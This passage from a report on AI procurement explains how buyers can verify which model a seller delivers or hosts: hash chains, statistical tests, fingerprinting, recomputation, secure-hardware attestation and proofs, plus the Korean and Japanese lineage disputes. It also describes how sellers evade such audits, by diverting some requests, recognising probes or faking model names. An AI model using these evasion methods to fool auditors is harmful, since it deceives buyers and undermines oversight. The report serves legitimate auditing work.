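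The agency can sometimes avoid this problem by specifying how the integrator must deliver its changes. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter. The integrator can then deliver the original weights and the adapter separately. The agency checks the weights against the developer's hash and records another hash for the adapter. A match confirms that the base model is Model A, although the adapter can still change the model's behavior considerably.

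An agency can often repeat quantisation. If the integrator names the tool, its version and all the settings, the agency can quantise the developer's original file and compare the result with the delivered one. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat exactly, because small differences in how chips carry out the arithmetic can change the final weights, so a mismatch would not show that the integrator had lied.

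### Why a hash can't identify a hosted model

When the model runs on a host's machines, the agency receives only the model's answers and has no file to hash. Because the correct hash for Model A, version 2, is public, the host can send it to the agency while running something else. Aksoy's suppliers similarly put serial numbers from genuine Cisco products on counterfeits.

An honest host could also mislead the agency by accident. It might hash the copy of Model A in its storage and report a match, while a router sends half the requests to a cheaper model. The agency therefore needs evidence that connects the file to the answers it receives, such as hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a record of what it loaded.

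### How to keep the list from becoming paperwork

Vought complained that the old attestation policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". AIBOMs could easily have the same problem. An integrator's tool could generate a list, someone could sign it, and the agency could file it without comparing it to anything. The placeholder descriptions on Hugging Face show how readily people fill in a field without providing information.

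An AIBOM becomes evidence when the agency can connect its entries to the model that the seller delivered. For a model delivered as files, the contract should require:

- a hash for every model file, which the agency recomputes when the files arrive;
- the base model's hash or signature, which the agency gets directly from the developer;
- a record of each alteration, with the hash of the model before and after it;
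- the hash of the tested model in every test report;
- a new list whenever any of the files change.

The record of alterations should form a chain of hashes that starts with the developer's hash for Model A, continues with the hash after fine-tuning, and ends with the hash of the quantised file that the agency received. If the integrator fine-tuned the model again and forgot to update the record, the last hash wouldn't match the delivered file. The chain can't prove that fine-tuning produced one file from another, because a dishonest integrator could put the hash of an unrelated model in the middle. But it commits the integrator to specific files, which an expert can examine if the agency has copies.

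Developers' safety results often don't identify the exact file tested, and adding hashes to test reports would address this. The system card for Model A would include the hash of the model the developer tested. The fine-tuned assistant would have a different hash, so the agency could see that the card described another file. It could then ask for new tests, or ask the integrator to explain why the old ones still apply.

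The contract should also require the product to match its bill of materials. Friedman and Leiserson argue that a deviation can then be a breach of contract "on its face". This gives the seller a reason to check its entries before signing, and the agency doesn't have to prove that the deviation did harm.

An agency can't recompute the hashes for a hosted model, but it can require the host to sign a dated list of hashes for the files it loads, issue a new list whenever it changes them, and keep each old version of the files. The agency still has to trust the host, but the signed list is a specific claim that can be checked. In a dispute, an investigator can compare it with the stored files, much as NASA tested old aluminium against Sapa's certificates.

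Even an unverified list can save time when a contractor needs to find where a particular model is used. In July 2026 the Air Force Research Laboratory gave contractors about three weeks to report their uses of Anthropic's products. A contractor with current AIBOMs from its suppliers could have searched them for Claude in an afternoon, then used the remaining time to question the suppliers that had marked their base model "unknown" or "withheld".

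## Can a buyer tell which model is answering?

An agency that rents a model has no file to hash, so it has to work from the model's answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, set out the problem this creates. A seller names one model, and an auditor sends questions to the endpoint. For each question x, the named model would give each possible answer y with a certain probability. The auditor has to decide between two hypotheses:

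- Honest seller: P_endpoint(y | x) = P_named(y | x) for every question x.
- Substitution: the two probabilities differ for at least some questions.

The auditor sees one answer at a time, never these probabilities in full. Most models generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. The auditor therefore needs many answers and a reference to compare them with. The reference can be a copy of the named model on the auditor's own machines or an endpoint the auditor trusts, such as the developer's.

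### Asking the model for its name

Cai and colleagues asked four open-weight models and their 8-bit copies to identify themselves, 500 times each. The answers gave the model's family and developer at most, such as "Gemma" and Google DeepMind. Questions about size or precision got a correct answer less than 5% of the time. An agency that ordered the largest model in a family and received the smallest could therefore get a truthful reply and still not detect the substitution.

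The seller can also change how the model identifies itself. The researchers gave models from three other developers a standing instruction that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models then identified themselves correctly much less often. In the hypothetical document assistant, the integrator writes the standing instructions and may have an innocent reason to rename the assistant. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) left questions about the model's identity out of their audit in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* because sellers can easily fake the answers.

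### Comparing two batches of answers

It is more informative to compare a batch of answers from the endpoint with a batch from the reference. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two sets of answers are. It requires a rule for scoring how alike two answers to the same question are. Their rule counts the positions at which both answers have the same token (a word or a fragment of one). If k is that count, y and y′ are two reference answers, and z and z′ are two answers from the endpoint, then:

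MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 × E[k(y, z)]

E stands for the average over many pairs. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the endpoint. If a reference answer and an endpoint answer also match at 12 on average, the result is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, which is expected when one model wrote all the answers. If they match at only 10, the result is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4, which suggests that the two batches came from different models.

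Chance alone will usually move the result a little away from zero. To find out how large a result is suspicious, the auditor can run a permutation test:

1. Mix the two batches together, question by question.
2. Deal the answers at random into two new batches of the original sizes, and calculate the MMD between them.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Count how often the shuffled batches gave a result at least as large as the real one.

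If only 8 of the 1,000 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is 0.008. An auditor using the common cut-off of 0.05 would conclude that the endpoint's answers differ from the reference model's. With that cut-off, the test wrongly flags about 5% of honest endpoints.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on open-weight models they altered themselves. With 10 answers to each of 25 questions, it detected quantisation and watermarking (hidden patterns in a model's choice of words) 77.4% of the time in the median case. It nearly always detected a swap for an entirely different model, but missed about a quarter of swaps between some members of the Llama family.

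They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and no audit cost more than $1. Some endpoints' answers differed more from those of the published weights than a different model's would have. The test can't show why an endpoint differs. A company might have quantised the model, or its software might have mishandled the settings.

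Cai and colleagues got weaker results when they looked for 8-bit copies. On smaller models, the test detected the copy less than 20% of the time, even when the copy answered every question. The test did better on larger models, but a seller could defeat it by using the copy for only some of the answers. When the copy supplied only 20% of them, the test flagged the endpoint about as often as it would flag one that served only the advertised model.

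The test can be too sensitive for an agency that ordered a fine-tuned model. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples, and their test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the examples, even when these were computer code and the test questions came from Wikipedia. The integrator fine-tuned the document assistant at the agency's request, so its answers should differ from those of the original Model A. For a useful comparison, the agency would need a trusted copy of the fine-tuned model.

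### Recognising a model by its answers to chosen questions

Fingerprinting uses questions that different models tend to answer differently, and can suggest which model has been substituted. Lin and colleagues chose 55 questions, covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science, recent events and geography. They made each model give its reasoning in a fixed format so that a program could measure features such as the number of steps, their length and whether the final answer was right. They trained a classifier for each of 24 models on answers from the official endpoints. In tests on those endpoints, the classifiers averaged 0.968 out of 1 on the F1 score, which counts both missed and mistaken identifications.

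The researchers used the classifiers to audit 10 gateways, commercial services that offer many developers' models through a single endpoint. On OpenAI's official endpoint, the classifier recognised 97% of answers from GPT-5. Five of the nine gateways that sold GPT-5 scored between 89% and 97%, but the other four scored 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%.

These percentages don't measure the share of requests that reached the right model. If the classifier recognises 97% of genuine answers and never mistakes another model's answer for GPT-5's, a score of 48% would mean about half the answers were genuine (0.48 ÷ 0.97). But a gateway could get the same score by sending every request to GPT-5 with an added instruction that changed its style. The researchers therefore describe their results as signs of possible substitution.

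In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often to people in countries the developers don't serve. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The team audited three of the services, testing eight models on each. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 failed fingerprinting, and another three matched the right model but were unusually far from its official fingerprint. Two of the services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

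Because nobody outside these services knows what they really run, Zhang and colleagues also built six endpoints of their own, three honest and three not:

| Method | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting (a tool called LLMmap) | 3% | 5% |
| Comparing batches of answers (MMD) | 4.67% | 18.67% |

These error rates are encouraging, but the substitutes were a different model, a different version or a version without step-by-step reasoning. None was a quantised copy, which is much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell four models from their 8-bit quantised copies, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

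An agency that checks only a model's fingerprint can accept a service that performs much worse than the official one. All three shadow services matched the fingerprint of Gemini 2.5 Flash when they claimed to sell it. But on questions from a US medical licensing exam, the official endpoint was right 83.82% of the time and the shadow services about 37%. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

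Neither audit shows how often government suppliers substitute models. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 shadow services, whereas a government reseller is a known company that could lose its contracts. But the audits show that some sellers already substitute models, as Cai and colleagues feared, and that customers may keep using the service for a long time without noticing.

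### Benchmark scores and token probabilities

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, are better for measuring how good a model is than for identifying it. One of the shadow services sold a "GPT-4o-mini" that appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. When Zhang and colleagues tested both models on graduate-level science questions, the models scored 44.61% and 42.93%. An auditor who used only those questions could easily have confused them. The difference was clearer in competition mathematics, where GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33%.

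Quantised copies are even closer to the original. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a broad knowledge test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%. On the science questions, the copy happened to score higher. A seller can also program its router to recognise questions from public benchmarks and send them to the real model. An agency can make this harder by writing its own questions and keeping them private.

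Token probabilities carry far more information than the text alone. Before choosing each token, a model calculates a probability for every possible token, and some endpoints return the highest few. Suppose the reference model gives "approved" a probability of 0.62 and "granted" 0.21 at some point in an answer. If the endpoint returns 0.61 and 0.22, ordinary differences between machines could explain the gap. If it returns 0.48 and 0.33, and similar gaps appear throughout the answer, the endpoint is probably running different weights.

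Cai and colleagues judged this the strongest software-only method because it can detect quantisation or a minor version change. But the probabilities also varied with the type of chip and the version of the software running the model, so an auditor has to learn how much variation is normal. The auditor also needs the model's weights to calculate the reference probabilities, and a seller can withhold the probabilities its own system produces. In March 2025, Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service returned none, while OpenAI returned the top 20.

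### Catching a seller that diverts some requests

Suppose the integrator's router sends 10% of requests, chosen at random, to a cheaper model, and a test question exposes that model half the time it reaches it. Each test question then has a 5% chance (0.10 × 0.50) of exposing the diversion. The chance that n questions all fail to expose it is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 4.8% for 59 questions, so the agency would have a 95% chance of at least one exposure. If the integrator diverted only 1% of requests, the agency would need 598 questions for the same chance.

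This calculation assumes that a probe never flags a genuine answer from Model A. Real probes do. If they flag just 2% of genuine answers, an honest integrator has a 70% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁹) of triggering at least one flag in 59 probes. A single flag is then very weak evidence, and the agency has to count flags:

| Probes | Agency objects if it gets | Chance of wrongly objecting to an honest integrator | Chance of catching the 10% diversion |
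|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | At least 1 flag | 70% | 98% |
| 59 | At least 4 flags | 3% | 58% |
| 200 | At least 8 flags | 5% | 97% |

Even a 2% false-alarm rate per probe therefore more than triples the work needed for a reliable result. The last column uses a flag rate of 6.8% per probe when the integrator is diverting requests, which includes false alarms on genuine answers (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02).

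Even the 200-probe test can flag honest sellers. If an agency used it on 100 sellers, of whom 5 were diverting requests, it would expect to flag about 5 diverting sellers and 5 honest ones. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate, for example by asking for the host's log, but a poor basis for accusing anyone of fraud.

More probes help only if the false alarms are random. If an honest integrator adds a standing instruction that makes the probes flag 6.8% of Model A's answers, no number of probes can distinguish its endpoint from the one that diverts a tenth of its requests.

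### When an honest seller changes a setting

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *CertClaim* that this problem is serious in practice. They studied services that write computer code, where the seller controls settings such as the standing instructions and whether the model reasons step by step before answering. They ran an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine configurations that an honest seller might use, and audited it with six existing methods. Every method wrongly flagged the model in at least one configuration. When step-by-step reasoning was off, three methods, including the MMD test, flagged it in every audit.

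Collecting more evidence made the errors more common. When the researchers compared open-weight models only with their default configurations, they wrongly flagged an average of 23.7% of honest audits in one group of their own measurements. With four times as much evidence, the figure rose to 37%, because the larger sample made it easier to detect a real but innocent difference.

Some honest changes of setting altered the model's behavior more than quantising it to 4 bits did, so an auditor cannot solve this by ignoring small differences. A tolerance wide enough to pass every honest configuration also passed the 4-bit copy.

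CertClaim, Lu and colleagues' proposed method, makes the permitted settings part of the claim. The auditor lists every configuration the seller may use and collects reference results for each. The auditor then compares the endpoint with each configuration, using several kinds of evidence, such as how the model works through a coding task and how it answers separate probes. The auditor rejects the seller's claim only if no single configuration fits all the evidence. If different configurations were allowed to account for different tests, a substitute could pass by resembling Model A with reasoning on in one test and with reasoning off in another.

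In tests on eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, CertClaim detected 97% of substitutions on average at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest audits. When a seller diverted about a quarter of its traffic, one round of testing detected it between 71% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

The test still misses some substitutes, especially models made by blending the claimed model's weights with those of a close relative. Sellers that recognise the test can also evade it. When the claimed model secretly answered half of one important set of probes, detection of the 4-bit copy fell to 15%. After seeing ten leaked audits, a simple program could recognise almost every later audit that used invented tasks, but only about 1% of those that used real problems from the same software projects as ordinary customers' requests. An agency should therefore base its probes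 on its own everyday work.

Lu and colleagues tested only coding services, so their error rates may not apply to a document assistant, but the idea of listing permitted settings should still apply. If the agency's contract lists the standing instructions, reasoning modes and precisions that the integrator may use, the agency can collect reference answers for each. If the contract specifies only "Model A, version 2", the integrator can blame almost any odd result on a change of settings, and that may well be the true cause.

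### Attestation by secure hardware

A host that cooperates can provide much better evidence than answers alone. Some processors can run a model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that the host's own staff can't read or alter. The chip can then attest to what it is running:

1. The processor hashes the software as it starts, and that software hashes the model's weights as it loads them.
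2. The agency sends a random number, so that the host can't reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the random number with a private key that its manufacturer can vouch for.
4. The agency checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.

The host could copy a bare hash, but it can't forge the chip's signature without breaking the hardware's security. Nvidia offers this feature on its Hopper and Blackwell chips. Cai and colleagues measured what it costs on one Hopper chip running a small Llama model:

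| | Without secure hardware | With secure hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, one request at a time | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 |
| Wait for the first token, one request | 65 milliseconds | 71 milliseconds |
| Wait for the first token, 64 requests | 68 milliseconds | 79 milliseconds |

A busy host would lose only about 3% of its output, so the slowdown is not a strong reason to refuse. The larger obstacle to adoption is that the host has to own suitable chips and set up its software for them.

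The agency also has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host. A stolen signing key or a flaw in the chip's built-in software could allow false reports. Attackers can sometimes extract secrets from sealed-off areas by measuring side effects such as timing or power use. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) says that this kind of attestation doesn't extend to some other AI chips, such as Amazon's Trainium.

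An attestation covers only the machine that made it. If the integrator's router sends 90% of requests to an attested machine and the rest elsewhere, the attestation is still true. To confirm that an answer came from the attested machine, the agency needs a connection that ends inside that machine's sealed-off area, or a signature on each answer from a key that exists only there. It also needs someone to inspect the software that runs the model, since a hash of an unfamiliar program shows only that the program hasn't changed.

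### Recomputing sampled answers

An auditor with the right weights can check an answer by running the model again. Simply comparing the two texts doesn't work, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on their type and how many requests they are handling, and these differences can change the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one large model received the same input 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and produced 80 different answers.

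The Token-DiFR method checks an answer one token at a time. A model gives each possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise is generated from a number called a seed, which the agency can set in some systems. An auditor with the same weights, seed and settings can work out which token should have been picked at each point.

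Suppose the model scores "approved" at 3.1 and "granted" at 2.8, and the noise adds 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 3.3 and 3.7, so the model should choose "granted". If the answer contains "approved" instead, the auditor records a gap of 0.4, then continues from the text of the actual answer so that one difference doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. Honest hosts produce few gaps, since more than 98% of their tokens match exactly. A different or heavily quantised model produces more gaps, and larger ones.

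Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish 4-bit copies of a model from the original almost perfectly using about 300 tokens, roughly a page of text. Smaller changes, such as storing the model's working memory at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The host does no additional work, and checking an answer is faster than writing it because the auditor's machine can process all the tokens at once.

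Recomputation is also a good way to catch diversion. If it always exposes a diverted answer, checking 29 answers chosen at random gives a 95% chance of catching a seller that diverts 10% of requests. With probes that work only half the time, the agency would need 59 for the same chance. The agency can also check ordinary answers after receiving them, so the seller has no special test questions to recognise.

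The auditor needs the model's full input, including the standing instructions and retrieved passages. An integrator may consider its instructions a trade secret, and the passages may contain sensitive government files. The auditor's hardware matters too. For one of the three models that Karvonen and colleagues tested, differences between machines running the model as specified hid the smallest changes until the researchers used matching equipment or combined the scores differently.

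Hosts can also send the auditor a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, which revealed 4-bit copies after only two tokens. The fingerprint doesn't prove that the right model wrote the answer, because a host could write it with another model and then run the text through the right one to create the fingerprint. But this would require the computation that the host was trying to avoid.

### Checks that keep the weights secret

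Developers of closed models usually won't give an agency their weights, but they may agree to a more limited arrangement. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for uses including procurement checks. A trusted auditor gets access to each model once, before deployment, and uses a secret key to choose a set of words for it. The auditor then trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its reasoning summaries, the short explanations that some services show beside their answers. Later, the auditor can count those words in a summary without access to the host's machines.

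This method, SumMark, caught between 97.5% and 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest summaries. The models were small, with up to 7 billion weights. Rewriting the summaries using two languages cut detection to 79% in mathematics. In the worst case, a forged watermark passed 63% of the time. SumMark also checks only the summary, so a seller could have Model A write the summary and a cheaper model write the answer.

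Cryptographic proofs could show which model produced each answer. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without disclosing them. For each answer, the host then produces a mathematical proof that it ran the right calculation with those weights. Anyone can check the proof without trusting the host or a chip manufacturer.

Producing such proofs used to be too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) cited a system that needed about 2,646 seconds for each token from a model with 7 billion weights, or about 61 days for a 2,000-token answer. Proofs have become much faster since then. *Sable* (2026), a paper on a rival system, describes how Anthropic's FlashProve can prove the calculations of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights. According to Song, FlashProve takes around 71 to 93 times as long, per chip, as an ordinary system does to process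 the same text. An agency could use it to check a small sample of answers, but hardly all of them.

Song also points out that FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while hosts normally run models with rounded decimals. The two versions can give different answers, and when they do, an honest host can't produce a proof. Sable proves the exact calculation, but its main proof leaks a little information about the model's weights each time. About 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights of a closed model, so Sable is better suited to open-weight models.

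FlashProve-Next, Song's own system, works with the host's normal arithmetic. It saves time by checking random samples of the calculation behind each answer. In one test, it took 450 seconds to prove an answer from a very small model with 0.6 billion weights. Checking a proof of that size took about a hundredth of a second. Song has not yet finished proving mathematically that this faster version keeps everything secret.

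Sampling also leaves room to cheat. At the default settings, a host could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would take about 6.6 times as much work to prove. However, a host that sent a whole request to a cheaper model would fail even at the default settings, because almost all of the calculation would be wrong. The system is therefore better suited to catching a dishonest router than small changes within an answer.

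### Which tests suit which buyer

The agency's choice depends mostly on which reference it can get:

| Reference available to the agency | Most useful methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The exact weights it ordered | Recomputing sampled answers; comparing token probabilities | The auditor needs the full input and the host's settings |
| An official endpoint for the same model | Fingerprinting; comparing batches of answers in every permitted configuration | Quantised copies and small diversions are hard to detect |
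| Only the seller's endpoint | Hardware attestation; cryptographic proofs; watermarks that an auditor arranged in advance | The host or developer has to cooperate |

An agency that buys an unmodified open-weight model is in the best position to check which model is answering. It can download the weights and recompute a sample of answers, or hire a laboratory with suitable chips to do so. Token-DiFR works even if the host won't share a seed, as long as the agency can turn off the random choice of words for its test questions.

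For an unmodified closed model, the agency can open its own account with the developer and collect reference answers to compare with the intermediary's. This would probably expose a swap for a much cheaper model. It wouldn't reveal a change the developer made to its own endpoint, because the reference answers would change too.

The document assistant is harder to check because Model A is closed and the integrator has fine-tuned it, so no official endpoint serves the right version for comparison. The agency could ask the cloud host for an endpoint that serves the fine-tuned model directly, under the agency's own account. It could then send the same complete requests, including the standing instructions and retrieved passages, to that endpoint and through the integrator. A consistent difference between the answers would suggest that the integrator's router was using another model. If the host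 had quantised the model on both routes, the answers would still match, and the agency would need attestation or a proof to detect this.

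## Can a buyer tell what a model was built from?

An agency can know which model answers its questions without knowing the model's lineage, meaning the earlier models its maker started from. A firm that has fine-tuned and renamed an open-weight model can truthfully say that the endpoint runs the firm's own model.

South Korea and Japan both ran into this problem while funding companies to develop national AI models. No reseller stood between the government and the developer in these projects, but they are still relevant to procurement because South Korea's science ministry had to write a rule about lineage and decide whether finished models met it, as a purchasing agency would. The ministry also had far more access than most buyers get.

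### South Korea's rule

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched its contest in 2025 with five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. The state lends the teams computing power and eliminates some of them after each evaluation, until two remain. According to the news site Digital Today, the ministry asked in its guidance for a domestic model whose makers had done everything from design to pre-training (the first and largest stage of training). A fine-tuned version of an overseas model did not qualify.

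The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports the fuller definition the ministry gave in January 2026. A team had to train its model "from scratch" with its own architecture, data and learning process, although it could use open-source tools. It had to respect open-source licences, and no outside licence could limit the country's control of the model.

The technical part of this rule mostly concerns where training began. A developer working from scratch starts with random weights, which training then adjusts. The trade site KoreaTechDesk reported that the ministry looked for evidence of random starting weights and a complete record of training. That standard is clear, but the finished model file contains no record of its starting weights.

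### The claim against Upstage

On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the start-up Sionic AI, published an analysis claiming that Upstage had derived its model, Solar Open 100B, from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko's main evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights, a small group of weights that keep the signals inside a model within a workable range.

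Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers, a and b, point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares. The fraction equals 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

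Most of a model's weights are spread on both sides of zero, so unrelated models have a cosine similarity close to 0, and a score of 0.97 would be strong evidence that two models are related. LayerNorm weights, however, usually start at 1 and stay positive, so those of any two models point in roughly the same direction, whatever their patterns. For example, if one model has the weights (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and another has (1.1, 1.0, 0.9), the patterns are opposites, but the cosine similarity is 2.98 ÷ 3.02, or about 0.99. Subtracting each list's average leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), whose cosine similarity is −1. This corrected measure is called the Pearson correlation.

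Sionic AI made the same correction to its own work. In Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, the company compared Solar and GLM with a model that really does derive from GLM and with an unrelated one from Microsoft:

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 on average, up to 0.99 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tuned GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
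| Phi and Solar | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Ko's original figure would also have implicated Microsoft. Sionic AI withdrew the conclusion and added that LayerNorm weights alone can't settle the question either way, because the ones it compared make up less than 0.0002% of the model. Digital Today reported that Ko also apologised on social media.

Upstage had answered within a day. On 2 January its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to about 70 people from industry and government, according to Digital Today. The logs included the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. If a model gives the correct token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln(p). Solar's vocabulary has 196,000 tokens, so an untrained model that treats them as equally likely has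 a loss of ln(196,000), or about 12.2. Training gradually lowers the loss. A copy of a working model would normally start with a much lower loss, because it can already predict text. KoreaTechDesk reported that Upstage's loss curves started high and fell steadily.

A company could invent a log, just as Sapa invented test results. A series of checkpoints is harder to fake, because each one has to be a working model that is slightly better than the last. An auditor could also resume training from one checkpoint and see whether the result comes close to the next.

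Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. Kim compared the two models' tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, and found that they shared about 80,000 entries, or 41% of Solar's vocabulary. Kim said tokenizers from the same family usually share more than 70%. But the same 80,000 entries are about 53% of GLM's smaller vocabulary of 150,000, so the percentage depends on which model's vocabulary is used as the base. A firm can also give a copied model a new tokenizer and retrain it. Kim also argued that because the disputed weights were only 0.0004% of the model, the other 99.9996% was completely different. That doesn't follow, because Ko hadn't compared the other weights.

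The scrutiny did reveal that Upstage had not properly credited open-source code used in the software for running Solar, a smaller problem that it fixed by correcting the licence wording.

### Why the ministry eliminated Naver

Naver Cloud had given one of its models an encoder, which converts images or sound into numbers a language model can use. Jie, writing for the Korean business site The Investor, identified the encoder as coming from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL 32B. Public criticism began after the teams presented their models on 30 December, but nobody needed a forensic test to find the outside weights. At the ministry's briefing, which Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) transcribes, Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said Naver's own technical report disclosed that it used an open model's weights for video and audio.

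Naver replied that it had trained the core of the model itself, and that the encoder was only an "optic nerve" passing signals to that core. It said it had chosen a proven component for efficiency and compatibility, and that a different model was its main entry. Later it told the ministry that it had its own encoders and had made little use of Alibaba's, but the ministry said this explanation came too late to be considered.

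Ryu called using outside encoders a common approach, but he objected that Naver had frozen the weights, meaning that it used them without further training. He wanted teams to do the training themselves "rather than free-riding on someone else's training experience".

On 15 January the ministry eliminated both Naver and NC AI. Only NC AI would have been eliminated on scores alone, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026). Naver accepted the decision and did not try to re-enter. Ten outside experts had reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs, and the ministry said every other team met the standard. Evaluators criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom credited open-source work, but the ministry treated this as an ethical shortcoming, not grounds for disqualification. SK Telecom said its model resembled one from DeepSeek only in the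 code for running it.

Outsiders raised both disputes in public, and they were wrong about Upstage's weights and right about Naver's. The government obtained the records and ruled on them. Its evidence against Naver came from Naver itself, so the case shows that disclosure works when a company is candid. It doesn't show whether the panel would have found the encoder if Naver had left it out of its report.

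Korean academics disagreed about whether the ministry had chosen the right rule. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University thought that a model meant for national infrastructure must not carry a risk of technological dependence. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University argued that what matters is the right and ability to modify and run the model, not who first trained it. Which view suits a buyer depends on the risk the buyer is concerned about. Naver had a copy of the encoder's weights under an open licence, so Alibaba could hardly switch it off. But if Alibaba's training had left a hidden flaw in the encoder, freezing the weights would have preserved that flaw.

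Practical use, rather than lineage, decided a later round. Motif Technologies, a start-up, took the vacant place, and the ministry had the experts check a minimum standard of independence alongside their scoring (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif because it rated the model lower for practical use, although Motif had the best score on an international benchmark (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed criteria (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). LG, SK Telecom and Upstage remain, and the ministry plans to choose the final two early in 2027 (박, 2026, *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*).

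### Rakuten AI 3.0

Japan's GENIAC programme, which the economy ministry promotes, helps companies pay for the computing needed to develop AI, and it covered part of the training cost of Rakuten AI 3.0. The technology company Rakuten announced the model in December 2025, describing it as Japan's largest high-performance AI model, with about 700 billion weights. Rakuten (2025) said the company had developed the model by "leveraging the best models from the open source community", and also wrote of the benefits of "developing models in-house". Neither Rakuten (2025) nor Rakuten (2026), the announcement of the public release on 17 March 2026, named any of those open-source models.

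Rakuten published the weights with a configuration file, which lists a model's structure so that other software can load it. Within a day, internet users noticed that the file gave the model's type as "deepseek_v3". King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026) reports that the number of layers (61) and their width (7,168) also matched DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion weights. Rakuten had released its model under the Apache 2.0 licence without DeepSeek's licence notice. After criticism, it added a file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright.

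The configuration file shows that Rakuten used DeepSeek's architecture, but it doesn't show that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights, because a company could train a model of the same design from random weights. The Taiwanese technology site King of Computer Media therefore claims more than the file shows when it calls the model a "reskin". The copyright notice and Rakuten's own reference to open-source models make it much more likely that Rakuten did start from DeepSeek's weights. Comparing the two models' published weights would settle the question.

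Neither of Rakuten's announcements mentions a rule that GENIAC models must start from scratch, so using DeepSeek may have been within the programme's terms. Omitting DeepSeek from the announcements would be more serious in a purchase that restricts foreign models. A US defence contractor could have read both, assumed the model was Japanese and not learned that it might fall under the ban on DeepSeek in section 1532. The contractor would have found the link to DeepSeek by opening one small text file.

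A clean configuration file is much weaker evidence than an incriminating one, because a seller can change the model type in the file and adjust the accompanying software to match in an afternoon.

### Testing the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derived model stays close to its base even though its hash is completely different. Sionic AI found that fine-tuning had changed more than 90% of INTELLECT-3's LayerNorm values in the first few layers, but the average change in the first layer was only about 0.0005. A frozen component like Naver's is even easier to trace, since its weights should match the original exactly.

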